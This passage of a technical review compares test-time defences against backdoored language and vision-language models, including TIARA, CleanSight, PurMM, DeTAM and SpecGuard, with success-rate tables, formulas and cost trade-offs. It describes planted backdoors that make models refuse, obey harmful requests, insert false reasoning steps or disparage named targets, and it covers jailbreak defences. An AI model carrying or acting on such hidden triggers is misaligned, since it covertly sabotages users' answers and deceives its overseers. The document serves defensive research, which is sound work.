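Jiang and colleagues planted a backdoor in two models that made them refuse to answer when the image had a small black square in the middle. ScienceQA and IconQA are sets of questions about images, and Flickr30k is a set of images to caption. The clean scores measure accuracy on the questions and similarity to human captions on Flickr30k.

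| Model | Task | ASR, before → after | Clean score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | ScienceQA | 99.6% → 0.8% | 87.3 → 84.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | IconQA | 84.4% → 4.0% | 82.3 → 80.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Flickr30k | 83.0% → 5.4% | 71.2 → 66.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | ScienceQA | 97.5% → 8.5% | 97.9 → 90.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | IconQA | 93.1% → 31.5% | 97.2 → 93.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Flickr30k | 85.5% → 27.3% | 47.8 → 46.2 |

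PurMM needs no clean data, either in advance or at test time, but it reduces performance on clean inputs. Some group of tokens always has the highest average, so PurMM blanks part of every image, even when there is no trigger. On clean ScienceQA questions, LLaVA loses 2.6 points and InternVL loses 7.6. An operator with clean examples could add a threshold and skip images in which no group stands out, but PurMM would then need the same kind of data as CleanSight.

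Jiang and colleagues also report how often the model answers triggered questions correctly after the defence, which ASR does not measure. For LLaVA on ScienceQA, the defence raised this from 0.4% to 83.9%, close to the defended model's 84.6% on clean questions. The defence therefore restores correct answers as well as stopping the attack, at least for a trigger that covers very little of the image. They also tested other small triggers, but none that spread over the whole image, as some in the CleanSight tests do.

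If PurMM were applied to text unchanged, it would most likely single out the start marker, so it would need a mask like TIARA's. Blanking words is also riskier than blanking parts of an image, because neighbouring parts of an image often contain similar information, whereas removing one number can make a mathematics problem unsolvable.

### Tracing a backdoor to particular heads

AtPatch, CleanSight and PurMM all treat the token with too much attention as the trigger. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead look for the attention heads that cause the planted behaviour, whatever their attention patterns. Their analysis runs offline and requires the trigger and the planted answer, so it can't protect a model against an unknown backdoor, but it can show an operator where in the model a known backdoor operates.

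They record each head's average output at the last position of triggered prompts. Then they run a clean prompt *x*, replace the output $o_h$ of one head with that average $\bar o_h$, and measure how much likelier the planted answer *y*′ becomes:

$$\text{effect of } h = P\big(y' \mid x,\; o_h = \bar o_h\big)^{1/|y'|} - P\big(y' \mid x\big)^{1/|y'|}$$

Here $|y'|$ is the number of tokens in the planted answer. The exponent turns the probability of the whole answer into an average per token, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. Yu and colleagues average this effect over 96 triggered prompts and 1,000 clean ones.

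They then tried two ways of stopping the backdoor. One sets the outputs of the 32 highest-ranking heads to zero. The other sums the average outputs of those heads into a single vector and subtracts it from the model's internal vector at the last position in one layer. The table gives ASR for both, using the layer where subtracting the vector was most effective.

| Model | Planted behaviour | No defence | 32 heads removed | Vector subtracted |
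|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wrong news category | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Obeys harmful requests | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong news category | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Obeys harmful requests | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% |

Yu and colleagues say that removing about 3% of heads cuts ASR by over 90%, but this holds for two of the six backdoors, both in Llama.

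Even the good figures overstate how well these methods repair the model. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a LessWrong post, reproduced the fixed-refusal tests and used a language model to judge the answers. With 32 heads removed, Llama's ASR was 65%, but about 99% of its answers were still refusals. Many had only changed from "I am sorry" to "We are sorry", which the exact-match rule counted as a failed attack. With the vector subtracted, Llama gave good answers to 30% of triggered prompts, compared with the 66% expected without a backdoor. For Qwen, the figures were 21% and 74%.

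ASR was also a poor guide to choosing the layer. In the reproduction, subtracting the vector in layer 20 of Llama gave the lowest ASR, but subtracting it in layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers. This is another reason to count correct answers to triggered prompts, as Jiang and colleagues did, when tuning a defence on a planted backdoor.

Removing heads also harmed clean answers in the reproduction. Qwen began to do worse on ordinary prompts with only two heads removed, before the backdoor had weakened much, and it started to refuse harmless requests. This fits Lasnier and colleagues' finding that triggers can work through heads the model uses for normal language.

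*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes a test closer to rebalancing, which made one attention head give equal weight to every position it could attend to. The head still passed information on but could no longer pick out the trigger. In the layers most important to the backdoor, flattening a single head this way lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. Yu and colleagues usually had to remove at least 16 heads for a large effect, so the number of heads a backdoor depends on seems to vary a great deal. The flattening was a diagnostic test, and using it as a defence would require knowing which head to flatten.

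Backdoor Attribution could help check TIARA. An operator who plants a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model knows its trigger, and can therefore rank the heads by their effect on the planted answer. If TIARA's gates open mostly for the top-ranked heads, its concentration score is identifying the heads behind the backdoor. If they open mostly for other heads and ASR still falls, TIARA may be stopping the attack by disrupting the model generally.

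### Borrowing from jailbreak defences

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse. The attacker works entirely through the prompt, without a backdoor in the model. *DETAM* (Li, Jiang and Wei, 2025) defends against jailbreaks by moving attention from the attacker's added text back to the harmful request, so that the model detects the request and refuses it.

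They choose the heads by comparing jailbreaks that failed with jailbreaks that worked. For each head, they calculate the average attention per token on the request, $A(P)$, and on the attacker's text, $A(T)$:

$$S = \frac{A(P) - A(T)}{A(P)}, \qquad \Delta S = \bar S_{\text{jailbreak failed}} - \bar S_{\text{jailbreak worked}}$$

A head with a high $\Delta S$ attends more to the request when the model resists. DeTAM strengthens these heads' attention to the request while the model writes the first few tokens of its answer, which usually determine whether it refuses. Li and colleagues use a language model to find the request in a new prompt.

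The published formulas appear to contain two errors that would affect a reimplementation. The method section selects heads with a strongly negative $\Delta S$, but the later analysis selects those with a strongly positive one, which fits the reasoning behind the method. The correction formula also multiplies entries of the causal mask by 5, which has no effect on visible positions because their entries in a standard mask are zero. Li and colleagues probably multiply the attention weights by 5 and rescale the row, which would raise a request's share of the attention from 0.10 to about 0.36.

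DeTAM lowered the average attack success rate across five kinds of jailbreak from 46.0% to 1.2% on Llama-2-7B and from 81.8% to 4.0% on Vicuna-13B. On Llama-2-7B, accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 29.4% to 26.6%. Wrongful refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose from 32% to 66% on one collection but fell from 92% to 86% on a second, harder one.

Heads chosen on Llama-2 also worked on Llama-3-8B, where the attack success rate for one jailbreak fell from 96% to 4%. Randomly chosen heads lowered it to 22%, so most of the drop came from emphasizing the request and the rest from the choice of heads.

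Some of this should also apply to backdoors. Comparing attacks that worked with attacks that failed, as Fan and colleagues did with tail risk, is a good way to find the attention heads that matter. If the trigger is a stray word next to an ordinary mathematics problem, strengthening attention to the problem should also leave less attention for the trigger.

Other parts of the method depend on the attack being a jailbreak. Li and colleagues know which words the attacker added, but the operator of a backdoored model doesn't. The trigger may also be the request itself, as in the attack that responds to questions about Joe Biden, and extra attention to the request would then strengthen the trigger. Correcting only the first few tokens suits a decision to refuse, but a BadChain attack inserts its false step later, in the middle of the reasoning. DeTAM also relies on a refusal that safety training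 has taught the model, but a backdoored model has to produce the correct answer, whatever it is.

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, let training decide both which heads to change and by how much. The model's own weights stay frozen. A chosen head's output at each position of the prompt is multiplied by a positive number $\alpha$, which depends on the head's query *q* at that position:

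$$\alpha = \exp\left[\lambda\, g\!\left(\frac{\tilde q \cdot w}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)\right]$$

Training determines *w* and *b* for each chosen head. The query is rescaled to a standard size ($\tilde q$), *g* is a fixed nonlinear function, and $\lambda$ limits the strength. A multiplier of 1 leaves the head unchanged, lower values weaken it, and higher values amplify it. The attention row keeps its proportions, so AttentionSwitch doesn't redistribute attention in the strict sense. But it can enlarge a head's output, as TIARA's mass reallocation can, and it learns from examples whether to strengthen or weaken a head.

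Obidov and colleagues trained it on 30 to 120 prompts, half of them harmful, and tested it on 2,115 other harmful prompts from nine kinds of attack, six of them absent from training. With 30 training prompts, OpenChat-3.5 rejected 91.6% of attacks, up from 43.2%, and answered 98.2% of ordinary prompts, down from 99.4%. Llama-3.1 rejected 99.6% of attacks, up from 87.5%, but also refused 13.2% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, up from 7.6%.

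An operator could train the same kind of scaling on a planted backdoor. It's unclear whether the scaling would also work against a different, unknown backdoor, because the two may have nothing in common. The nine jailbreaks, by contrast, are all meant to prevent the same refusal, so learning to protect that refusal helps against each of them.

### What each method needs

| Method | Signal | Correction | Data needed beforehand | Data needed at test time | Model type |
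|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIARA | Concentrated rows in heads with high tail risk | Smooths content attention and adds to its mass | 500 clean calibration prompts | None | Text-generating |
| AtPatch | Columns like those of reconstructed triggers | Puts in an average clean column, rescales the rest | Clean examples with reconstructed triggers | Stored average of clean attention | Image classifiers, one BERT test |
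| CleanSight | Unusual ratio of image to text attention | Masks the most attended image tokens | 200 clean images with questions | Stored means and deviations of clean ratios | Vision-language |
| PurMM | Group of image tokens with the most attention | Blanks those tokens and runs the model again | None | None | Vision-language |
| Backdoor Attribution | Heads that make the planted answer likelier | Removes their outputs or subtracts a vector | Known trigger and answer, with clean prompts | None | Text-generating |
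| DeTAM | Heads that neglect the request when a jailbreak works | Strengthens attention to the request | Jailbreaks that worked and failed | Location of the request in the prompt | Text-generating |
| AttentionSwitch | Heads chosen by training | Scales their outputs | 30–120 labelled prompts | None | Text-generating |

On a strict reading of "no parameter updates and no clean reference data", PurMM qualifies. TIARA uses clean calibration prompts, so it qualifies only if those don't count as reference data. AtPatch and CleanSight don't update the model's weights, but they don't qualify because they use a stored profile of clean attention to judge or correct each input.

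The difference between TIARA and CleanSight is small. Both store numbers computed from clean inputs, and operators of either method could delete the inputs afterwards. TIARA stores a few cut-offs, whereas CleanSight stores 96 means and 96 standard deviations and measures how far each new input is from all of them. CleanSight's more detailed profile will probably go out of date sooner when users start asking different kinds of questions.

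Backdoor Attribution and DeTAM would meet the requirements as worded, since they update no parameters and use no clean examples at test time. AttentionSwitch would also meet them if only the model's own parameters count, because it trains additional ones. But all three methods need examples of the attack, which are much harder to get than clean prompts when nobody knows the trigger. TIARA is the only method in the table that an operator could apply to a text-generating model with an unknown trigger without first planting a backdoor or redesigning the method.

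## Comparing attack suppression and clean-task quality with other no-update defences

Some defences work without changing the model's weights or adjusting its attention. They edit the prompt, add trusted examples to it, or run the model several times and compare the answers. Fan and colleagues tested five of these defences against TIARA. TIARA let through 11.5% of attacks on average, compared with 18.7% for the most effective of the five at blocking attacks. That defence does less damage to clean mathematics answers, though, so it can be the better choice for a service that is rarely attacked.

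### How the rivals work

ONION deletes words that look out of place. A small language model calculates the prompt's perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and then repeats the calculation with each word left out in turn. For a prompt *x* of *n* tokens, the perplexity and the suspicion score of word *i* are:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P(t_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})\Big), \qquad f_i = \text{PPL}(x) - \text{PPL}(x \text{ without word } i)$$

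ONION scores each word by how much more predictable the text becomes without it, and deletes every word that scores above a threshold. In the review "this cf film is dull", "cf" gets a high score. If the trigger is a topic or a style, there is no such word to delete.

Defensive Demonstrations put correctly answered examples of the same task before the user's prompt, which stays unchanged. Language models tend to continue the pattern in the examples they are given, and this can outweigh the trigger. In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried three ways of choosing the examples: at random, by similarity to the user's prompt, and at random with added explanations written by ChatGPT. The table gives the ASR for a backdoored Llama-2-7B that labels film reviews, with five examples for each label.

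| Trigger | No defence | ONION | Random examples | Similar examples | Examples with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.1% | 40.7% | 17.3% | 29.7% | 10.3% |
| Added sentence | 99.0% | 94.2% | 60.0% | 64.1% | 52.9% |
| Biblical style | 69.1% | 72.0% | 38.5% | 42.0% | 27.6% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 100% | 96.3% | 55.0% | 61.2% | 40.5% |

ONION helps much more against the rare-word trigger than against the others, and it makes the style attack slightly more successful. Mo and colleagues attribute such increases to ONION deleting harmless words, which leaves the model with broken sentences. The deletions also hurt performance on clean prompts. When the model sorts questions into six types, they cut its accuracy from about 97% to between 67% and 76%, depending on the attack.

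Demonstrations lower accuracy on the same questions by about 4 to 9 points, apparently in part because the model had never seen examples in its prompts during fine-tuning. Clean accuracy with five examples per type rose from 90.0% to 97.8% when Mo and colleagues also included examples in the fine-tuning data. An operator who tunes the model can therefore avoid much of the loss.

FABE borrows a technique called front-door adjustment from causal inference, which studies how to separate causes from correlations. When a hidden factor distorts the link between *x* and *y*, the technique estimates the effect of *x* by way of an intermediate step *m*:

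$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(m \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid m, x')\, P(x')$$

In a language model, *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, and *m* can be a rewritten prompt with the same meaning. The left-hand side is the probability of the answer if somebody sets the prompt to *x* regardless of the hidden factor. The inner sum averages over the other prompts *x*′ that could have led to the same rewrite, so that the answer depends on the meaning rather than the original wording. In the first version, Fan and colleagues describe FABE once as causal rewriting and once as an adjustment of activations during decoding, so it is somewhat unclear what they ran.

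LLMBD paraphrases the prompt several times, runs the suspect model on each paraphrase, and takes a majority vote. Suppose that each of five paraphrases has a 30% chance of keeping the trigger in working order, independently of the others. The attacker needs three of the five votes, and the chance of that is

$$10(0.3)^3(0.7)^2 + 5(0.3)^4(0.7) + (0.3)^5 \approx 0.16$$

The vote roughly halves the attacker's chance of success. But if a paraphrase keeps the trigger 70% of the time, the same calculation puts that chance at 0.84, so the vote helps the attacker. LLMBD should therefore do badly on topic triggers, because paraphrasing a question about Joe Biden doesn't change its topic.

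X-GRAAD looks for the trigger inside the model, and of the five it is the closest to TIARA. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, average the attention rows of all heads in all layers and add up how much attention each token receives. Every row sums to one, so these totals average exactly 1 per token. They also measure how strongly the model's preferred label depends on each token, using the length of the gradient of that label's score $\ell$ with respect to the token's embedding $e_k$. With $\bar a_{i,k}$ for the averaged weights, the score of token *k* is:

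$$\text{score}_k = \Big(\sum_i \bar a_{i,k} - 1\Big) \cdot \frac{\lVert \partial \ell / \partial e_k \rVert}{\text{average of } \lVert \partial \ell / \partial e \rVert \text{ over the tokens}}$$

A token that receives five times the average attention and has four times the average gradient scores 16. If the highest score in a text exceeds a threshold, X-GRAAD corrupts the highest-scoring tokens by inserting or replacing one or two characters, for example changing "cf" to "cxf". It uses the gradient as well as attention because a token can receive a lot of attention but barely affect the output.

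Das and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on clean texts, so the method corrupts words in about 5% of clean texts. For ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, they lowered it to the 65th percentile, which raises that share to about 35%. On BERT, ASR was 0% for three attacks on each of three datasets. The method did worse on DeBERTa, a later model of the same type, where one attack on news articles succeeded in 48.5% of cases.

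### The 36 settings

The revised comparison combines the three model families, four attacks and three tasks described earlier, which gives 36 settings. Fan and colleagues used five realisations of each attack, whereas in the first version they repeated each test with five random seeds. A seed changes how a repair method trains or how a model samples its words, but it hardly affects a deterministic defence like TIARA. The very small spread in TIARA's first results was therefore little evidence of how it would handle a slightly different backdoor, which the new design tests.

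The first version used exact answers to score attacks and clean responses on GSM8K, and text matching and similarity scores on UltraChat and HH-RLHF. It included 1,319 GSM8K problems, 2,000 UltraChat prompts and 1,000 HH-RLHF prompts.

The table gives the macro ASR over all 36 settings:

| Defence | Macro ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 96.9% |
| ONION | 56.6% |
| FABE | 23.4% |
| LLMBD | 21.9% |
| X-GRAAD | 20.8% |
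| Demonstrations | 18.7% |
| TIARA | 11.5% |

The 95% interval for TIARA runs from 9.9% to 13.2%, well below the average for every other defence, so its lead is unlikely to be due to the choice of test prompts or realisations. However, the interval doesn't cover attacks beyond the four kinds tested, which are a small sample of what attackers might do.

ONION's poor result is consistent with its design, which can help only when a few odd words carry the trigger. The other four competing defences are within five points of one another, although they work in different ways.

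In tests by Fan and colleagues, TIARA suppressed attacks about as well as three methods that repair the model's weights. Its macro ASR was 11.5%, while theirs ranged from 10.0% to 15.1%, so an operator gives up little attack suppression by leaving the model unchanged. CROW trains the model to keep its internal vectors consistent from layer to layer. BEEAR searches for changes to the embeddings that bring out unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite them. W2SDefense has the poisoned model learn from a weaker teacher.

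Other tests might rank these methods differently. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) cite several studies in which the success of methods like CROW and BEEAR varied with the model and the attack. They also found that a backdoor's direction in the model's internal vectors overlapped with the directions behind refusals. When they removed only the backdoor direction from the weights, the model gave more harmful answers. Accuracy on mathematics problems would not reveal that kind of damage. Their method, NEEDLE, protects the refusal directions, but the operator must already know the trigger.

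### Where the rivals do better

An average over 36 settings hides a good deal. The first version allows a closer look at Llama-3-8B, with each attack averaged here over the three tasks:

| Attack | TIARA | Demonstrations | LLMBD | FABE | W2SDefense (repair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEdit | 8.3% | 14.3% | 15.8% | 17.1% | 4.4% |
| VPI | 6.4% | 6.2% | 11.6% | 14.1% | 4.4% |
| BadChain | 8.3% | 17.6% | 14.5% | 16.9% | 6.4% |
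| EmbedX | 15.9% | 18.2% | 18.4% | 20.1% | 13.2% |

More than half of TIARA's lead over Demonstrations in this table comes from BadChain, and most of that comes from GSM8K, where the figures were 10.5% for TIARA and 28.2% for Demonstrations. An operator who worries mainly about planted reasoning steps therefore has a strong reason to prefer TIARA. TIARA and Demonstrations are level against style triggers (VPI), and all four no-update defences are fairly close against hidden embedding triggers (EmbedX).

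In three of the twelve combinations of attack and task, at least one other no-update defence beat TIARA. Demonstrations did so against VPI on GSM8K (3.7% vs. TIARA's 4.2%) and on HH-RLHF (5.5% vs. 6.7%). LLMBD and FABE both did so against EmbedX on UltraChat (16.9% and 18.4% vs. 18.7%). These margins are all small compared with the spread between seeds. At least one repair method beat TIARA in ten of the twelve combinations.

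Demonstrations still seems to have a real advantage over TIARA against VPI, because the advantage recurs on other models. In the first version's GSM8K tests, Demonstrations had a lower ASR than TIARA against VPI on six of seven models. On the largest reasoning model, ASR was 4.0% with Demonstrations and 11.2% with TIARA. This is probably because the VPI trigger is a request for a style, such as a pirate's, and several plainly answered examples return the model to a normal style.

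That success doesn't extend to every virtual prompt injection. Mo and colleagues tested Demonstrations on Llama-2-7B models backdoored to respond negatively about Joe Biden or OpenAI. The best choice of examples lowered the share of negative responses from 48.6% to 35.5% for Biden and from 80.7% to 55.3% for OpenAI, compared with 1.1% and 5.9% in clean models. The examples covered related topics such as Donald Trump and DeepMind, and a model can evidently treat those fairly while still disparaging its target. Nobody has tested TIARA on these topic triggers, so Demonstrations may still be the better defence there.

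### Results by model family and size

TIARA's macro ASR in the revised comparison was 10.6% on Llama-3-8B, and 9.8% and 14.1% on the other two families. The first version also covers larger models, but only for GSM8K. Here ASR is the average over the four attacks, and the last two columns give the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | ASR, TIARA | ASR, Demonstrations | Clean loss, TIARA | Clean loss, Demonstrations |
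|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.6% | 16.6% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 11.4% | 14.1% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 15.3% | 21.6% | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 17.0% | 22.1% | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 16.9% | 22.7% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9.6% | 18.0% | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-80B-A3B | 11.4% | 16.6% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The DeepSeek reasoning models are the hardest to defend with either method. BadChain is the worst case for Demonstrations, still succeeding about 40% of the time, perhaps because its false step sits inside the reasoning. Against TIARA, BadChain succeeds about 21% of the time and EmbedX about 22%. Fan and colleagues suggest that long reasoning dilutes the effect of a defence that acts only while the model reads the prompt.

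In all three families, both methods reduce clean accuracy less as models grow. TIARA lowers Llama-3-70B's clean accuracy by only half a point, a smaller drop than with Demonstrations. ASR under TIARA rises slightly with size, by about two points in each family. TIARA therefore suits large models better than the 36 settings suggest, provided clean accuracy is the main concern.

The first version gives two different values for TIARA's ASR against BadEdit on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, 5.4% in one table and 11.5% in another, although the undefended rate is the same in both. Using the higher value would raise that model's average in the table above from 9.6% to 11.1%.

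### What the defences do to clean answers

On clean GSM8K problems, the three families average 85.4% accuracy without a defence, 83.4% with Demonstrations and 82.3% with TIARA. The largest loss in a single family is 2.8 points for Demonstrations and 3.8 for TIARA. A service that mostly answers mathematics questions would give about 3 more wrong answers per 100 with TIARA than with no defence, which users may well notice.

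The 82.3% average matches the average from the first version's figures for the same three models, even though Fan and colleagues have since retuned the thresholds for each model family. Either the retuning didn't affect clean accuracy, or they measured clean accuracy before retuning.

FABE and LLMBD look worse in the first version. On Llama-3-8B, FABE lowered accuracy from about 82% to 77%. LLMBD lowered it to about 74% in three of the four backdoored models but only to 80.5% in the BadChain model, for no obvious reason. Mathematics problems are hard for methods that rewrite prompts, because a paraphrase that changes one number or drops one condition changes the answer.

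The results differ for open-ended answers. In the first version, TIARA lowered similarity to a clean model's responses by 0.5 to 2.3 points on UltraChat and HH-RLHF, while Demonstrations lowered it by 1.6 to 4.0 points. The drop was smaller with TIARA in six of eight settings. This doesn't necessarily mean that its answers were better, because examples in the prompt can change the length or layout of a response, which lowers its similarity to the reference even if the user would like it just as much.

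To check quality more directly, Fan and colleagues had GPT-4 compare responses from the backdoored Llama model with and without the first version of TIARA. They took 200 prompts from each collection, hid which response was which, and asked for a verdict with the responses shown in each order. If the two verdicts disagreed, they recorded a tie.

| Collection | Defended better | Tie | Defended worse |
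|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 4.5% | 83.5% | 12.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.0% | 88.5% | 8.5% |

The verdicts that weren't ties clearly favour the undefended responses, though Fan and colleagues stress the ties. On UltraChat the judge preferred the undefended response 24 times and the defended one 9 times. If the defence made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur in only about 1.4% of such tests. For the 17 to 6 split on HH-RLHF, the figure is about 3.5%. The harm may be greater than these counts indicate, because recording inconsistent verdicts as ties hides small differences. Roughly one conversational answer in ten seems to get worse, which the team attributes mostly to the model following detailed instructions less closely. No other defence was audited this way, so we can't tell whether TIARA or Demonstrations does less harm to conversation.

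### When the protection is worth the errors

Whether TIARA's protection justifies losing 3.1 points of accuracy depends on how often attacks come and how much harm each one does. Suppose a service receives 10,000 mathematics questions, one of which contains a trigger. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.969 without a defence and 0.115 with TIARA, so TIARA stops about 0.85 attacks. It also turns about 3.1% of the other 9,999 answers from right to wrong, which makes about 310 errors. TIARA is worth using in this example if one successful attack does more harm than 310/0.854, or about 360, ordinary wrong answers.

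In general, if a share *r* of requests contains a trigger and the defence costs *d* in clean accuracy, the break-even cost of an attack, counted in wrong answers, is

$$\frac{(1-r)\, d}{r\,(\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}})}$$

| Change | Attacks stopped | Extra wrong answers | Break-even cost of one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence to TIARA | 0.85 | 310 | about 360 errors |
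| No defence to Demonstrations | 0.78 | 200 | about 260 errors |
| Demonstrations to TIARA | 0.07 | 110 | about 1,500 errors |

The bottom row matters most to an operator who could use either defence. Demonstrations already stop most of the attacks, so switching to TIARA adds little protection and causes 110 more errors. On these figures, no defence is the best choice if an attack does less harm than 260 errors, Demonstrations if it does as much harm as 260 to 1,500 errors, and TIARA above that. An attack that changes a medical dose could easily do more harm than 1,500 wrong answers to homework questions.

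All three thresholds fall in proportion as attacks become more common, to about 36, 26 and 150 errors if one request in 1,000 contains a trigger. They also depend on the model. At one attack in 10,000 requests, the first version's figures for Qwen3-80B-A3B give about 120 errors for TIARA, 90 for Demonstrations and 580 for the switch.

The figure of 1,500 is very uncertain because it comes from dividing one small difference by another. The 1.1-point gap in clean accuracy is only about 44 of the three models' 3,957 answers. If 7% of answers change between right and wrong when the operator switches defences, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.9 points. The break-even figure would then be between about 400 and 2,700 errors.

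The illustration also simplifies in ways that could favour either method. It combines clean accuracy on mathematics with an ASR averaged over all three tasks. It counts a stopped attack as a full success, although the user may still receive a wrong answer. It also omits delay, a serious disadvantage of Demonstrations because they lengthen every prompt.

It also assumes that attackers don't adapt. Someone who knows the trigger can keep rewording the prompt until one version works. If the attempts are independent, the attacker has a better than even chance of success within four attempts against Demonstrations (18.7% per attempt) and six against TIARA (11.5%). The difference between the two rates matters more when honest users set off the trigger by happening to mention a topic, because they don't try again on purpose.

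### Detectors that refuse instead of answering

Some defences that leave the weights alone don't produce a repaired answer at all, and for that reason the 36 settings leave them out. Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, describe one that watches for working backdoors at almost no cost. It uses speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service, in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. If the draft gives a token the probability *q* and the main model gives it *p*, the main model accepts the token with probability *p*/*q*, or always if *p* is larger. Over all possible tokens, the chance of acceptance is

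$$\alpha = \sum_x \min\{p(x), q(x)\}$$

The rate at which the main model accepts the draft model's proposals is 1 when the two models agree completely and falls as they diverge. When a backdoor controls the main model's output, a clean draft model still predicts normal text, so the main model usually rejects more of its proposals. SpecGuard compares each request's acceptance rate with the usual range on clean traffic and raises an alarm if it falls outside that range. It doesn't matter whether the trigger is a word, a style or part of the system prompt, but the draft model must not contain the same backdoor.

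Wen and colleagues prove that the average drop in acceptance is at least the attack success rate times the size of the change in the main model's predictions, minus twice the normal disagreement between the main and draft models. If the draft model agrees with the main model 80% of the time on clean text, the normal disagreement is 0.2, so the proof guarantees a drop only when the backdoor shifts the predictions by more than 0.4 on average. An attack that replaces a whole answer would probably exceed that. BadChain inserts one false step into an otherwise normal solution, so its average shift may be far smaller. SpecGuard might still catch it, but the proof would not guarantee a drop in acceptance.

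A detector flags a request but doesn't change the model's answer, so the operator has to decide what to do next. If flagged requests were blocked, a detector that flagged every request would bring ASR to zero but leave users with no answers, and neither ASR nor accuracy measured only on answered requests would show this. Wen and colleagues therefore use the AUROC introduced earlier to measure how well the score separates triggered from clean requests, and this figure can't be compared with a macro ASR of 11.5%.

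A fair comparison must account for how the operator handles flagged requests. If the operator refuses them and each refused clean question counts as a wrong answer, the detector must catch about 88% of triggered requests to match TIARA's ASR, since 12% of 96.9% is about 11.5%. To match TIARA's loss of 3.1 points on mathematics, it can flag at most 3.6% of clean questions, since 3.6% of 85.4% is 3.1%. If the operator instead sends flagged questions to a trusted but weaker model that solves 70% of them, the detector can flag 20% of clean questions for the same loss. A good detector with a decent fallback could therefore compete with TIARA. Refusals also have the advantage of being visible to users, who may not notice a wrong answer.

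### How fair the comparison is

The choice of test probably put X-GRAAD at the greatest disadvantage. Das and colleagues built it for text classifiers and assumed that the trigger is a short, rare word. Fan and colleagues had to adapt it to models that generate text, which have no predicted label whose gradient it could use.

Attention totals also behave differently in text-generating models. In BERT every token can attend to every other, but in a text-generating model all positions can attend to the first token, while only the last position can attend to the last token. With perfectly even attention over 20 tokens, the first would receive a total of 3.6 and the last 0.05. Any attention sink would make this imbalance worse. Corrupting one or two characters also can't remove a pirate style. A score of 20.8% is respectable under these conditions, and a version designed for text-generating models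 might do better.

The defences also used different amounts of clean data. TIARA used 500 calibration prompts. Demonstrations drew on a pool of 5,000 clean interactions in the first version, while ONION, FABE and LLMBD need no trusted examples when they run. Demonstrations need less clean data than the size of that pool suggests. Random examples worked better than similar ones in all four rows of the first table in this section, so a large pool to search may add nothing, and Mo and colleagues wrote explanations for only 15 examples per label. The budgets for the repair methods are unclear, as the first version lists both 1,000 and about 2,000 examples for BEEAR.

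Demonstrations also uses a less strict definition of clean data. Mo and colleagues accept any example with a correct answer, even if it contains the trigger. TIARA's calibration prompts need no answers, but triggers among them can distort the thresholds. An operator with a few dozen checked answers and little confidence in the rest of the data may find Demonstrations easier to set up.

The comparison omits at least one defence that is easy to run. Mo and colleagues also asked a backdoored Llama-3-8B to assess its own answer critically and correct it, without giving it any clean examples. On film reviews, this lowered ASR from nearly 100% to between 23% and 38% for four kinds of trigger, and to 1.2% for a poisoned instruction. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points. The model has to answer twice, and a label is easier to reconsider than a long solution, but the method is simple enough that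 the next comparison should include it.

The test models date from 2024 and 2025, and operators now have much stronger ones. Larger models lost less clean-task quality in the tests, so the losses would probably be smaller on these newer models. Attack suppression is harder to predict, because many newer models reason at length, and TIARA let the most attacks through on the reasoning models.

Anyone who wants to repeat the tests has to start almost from scratch. Fan and colleagues mention released artifacts in the first version but give no link to code, and all the published results for TIARA are their own. The rival defences have had some outside scrutiny, which shows how much results can change between laboratories. Das and colleagues tested ONION against rare-word triggers in film reviews and found an ASR of 14% on BERT but 100% on RoBERTa, a closely related model. An operator who plants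 a harmless backdoor to check TIARA should therefore also run Demonstrations on the same copy of the model. This defence requires only a prompt template and a few answered examples, and the test would replace the most uncertain number in the trade-off with one from the operator's own service.

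## Choosing layers and phases, and measuring delay and memory

The break-even figures for TIARA and Demonstrations left out delay. TIARA's delay depends on how many layers it modifies, whether it stays active while the model generates its answer, and above all on prompt and answer length. For a service with long prompts and short answers, the published overhead of 12.9% is far too low.

### How many layers to modify

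In the first version, Fan and colleagues tested the defence against BadChain by applying it to each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers separately. It had almost no effect in the earliest and last layers and worked best in the middle ones, but modifying a single layer never stopped the attack reliably. Modifying every layer from the first to a chosen depth suppressed the attack much better and reduced clean accuracy only slightly.

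A backdoor that acts in many layers would explain this. Li and Kim had to undo the MLP changes in at least 12 consecutive layers to remove their backdoor. If TIARA corrects only one layer, heads in the next layer can attend to the trigger again.

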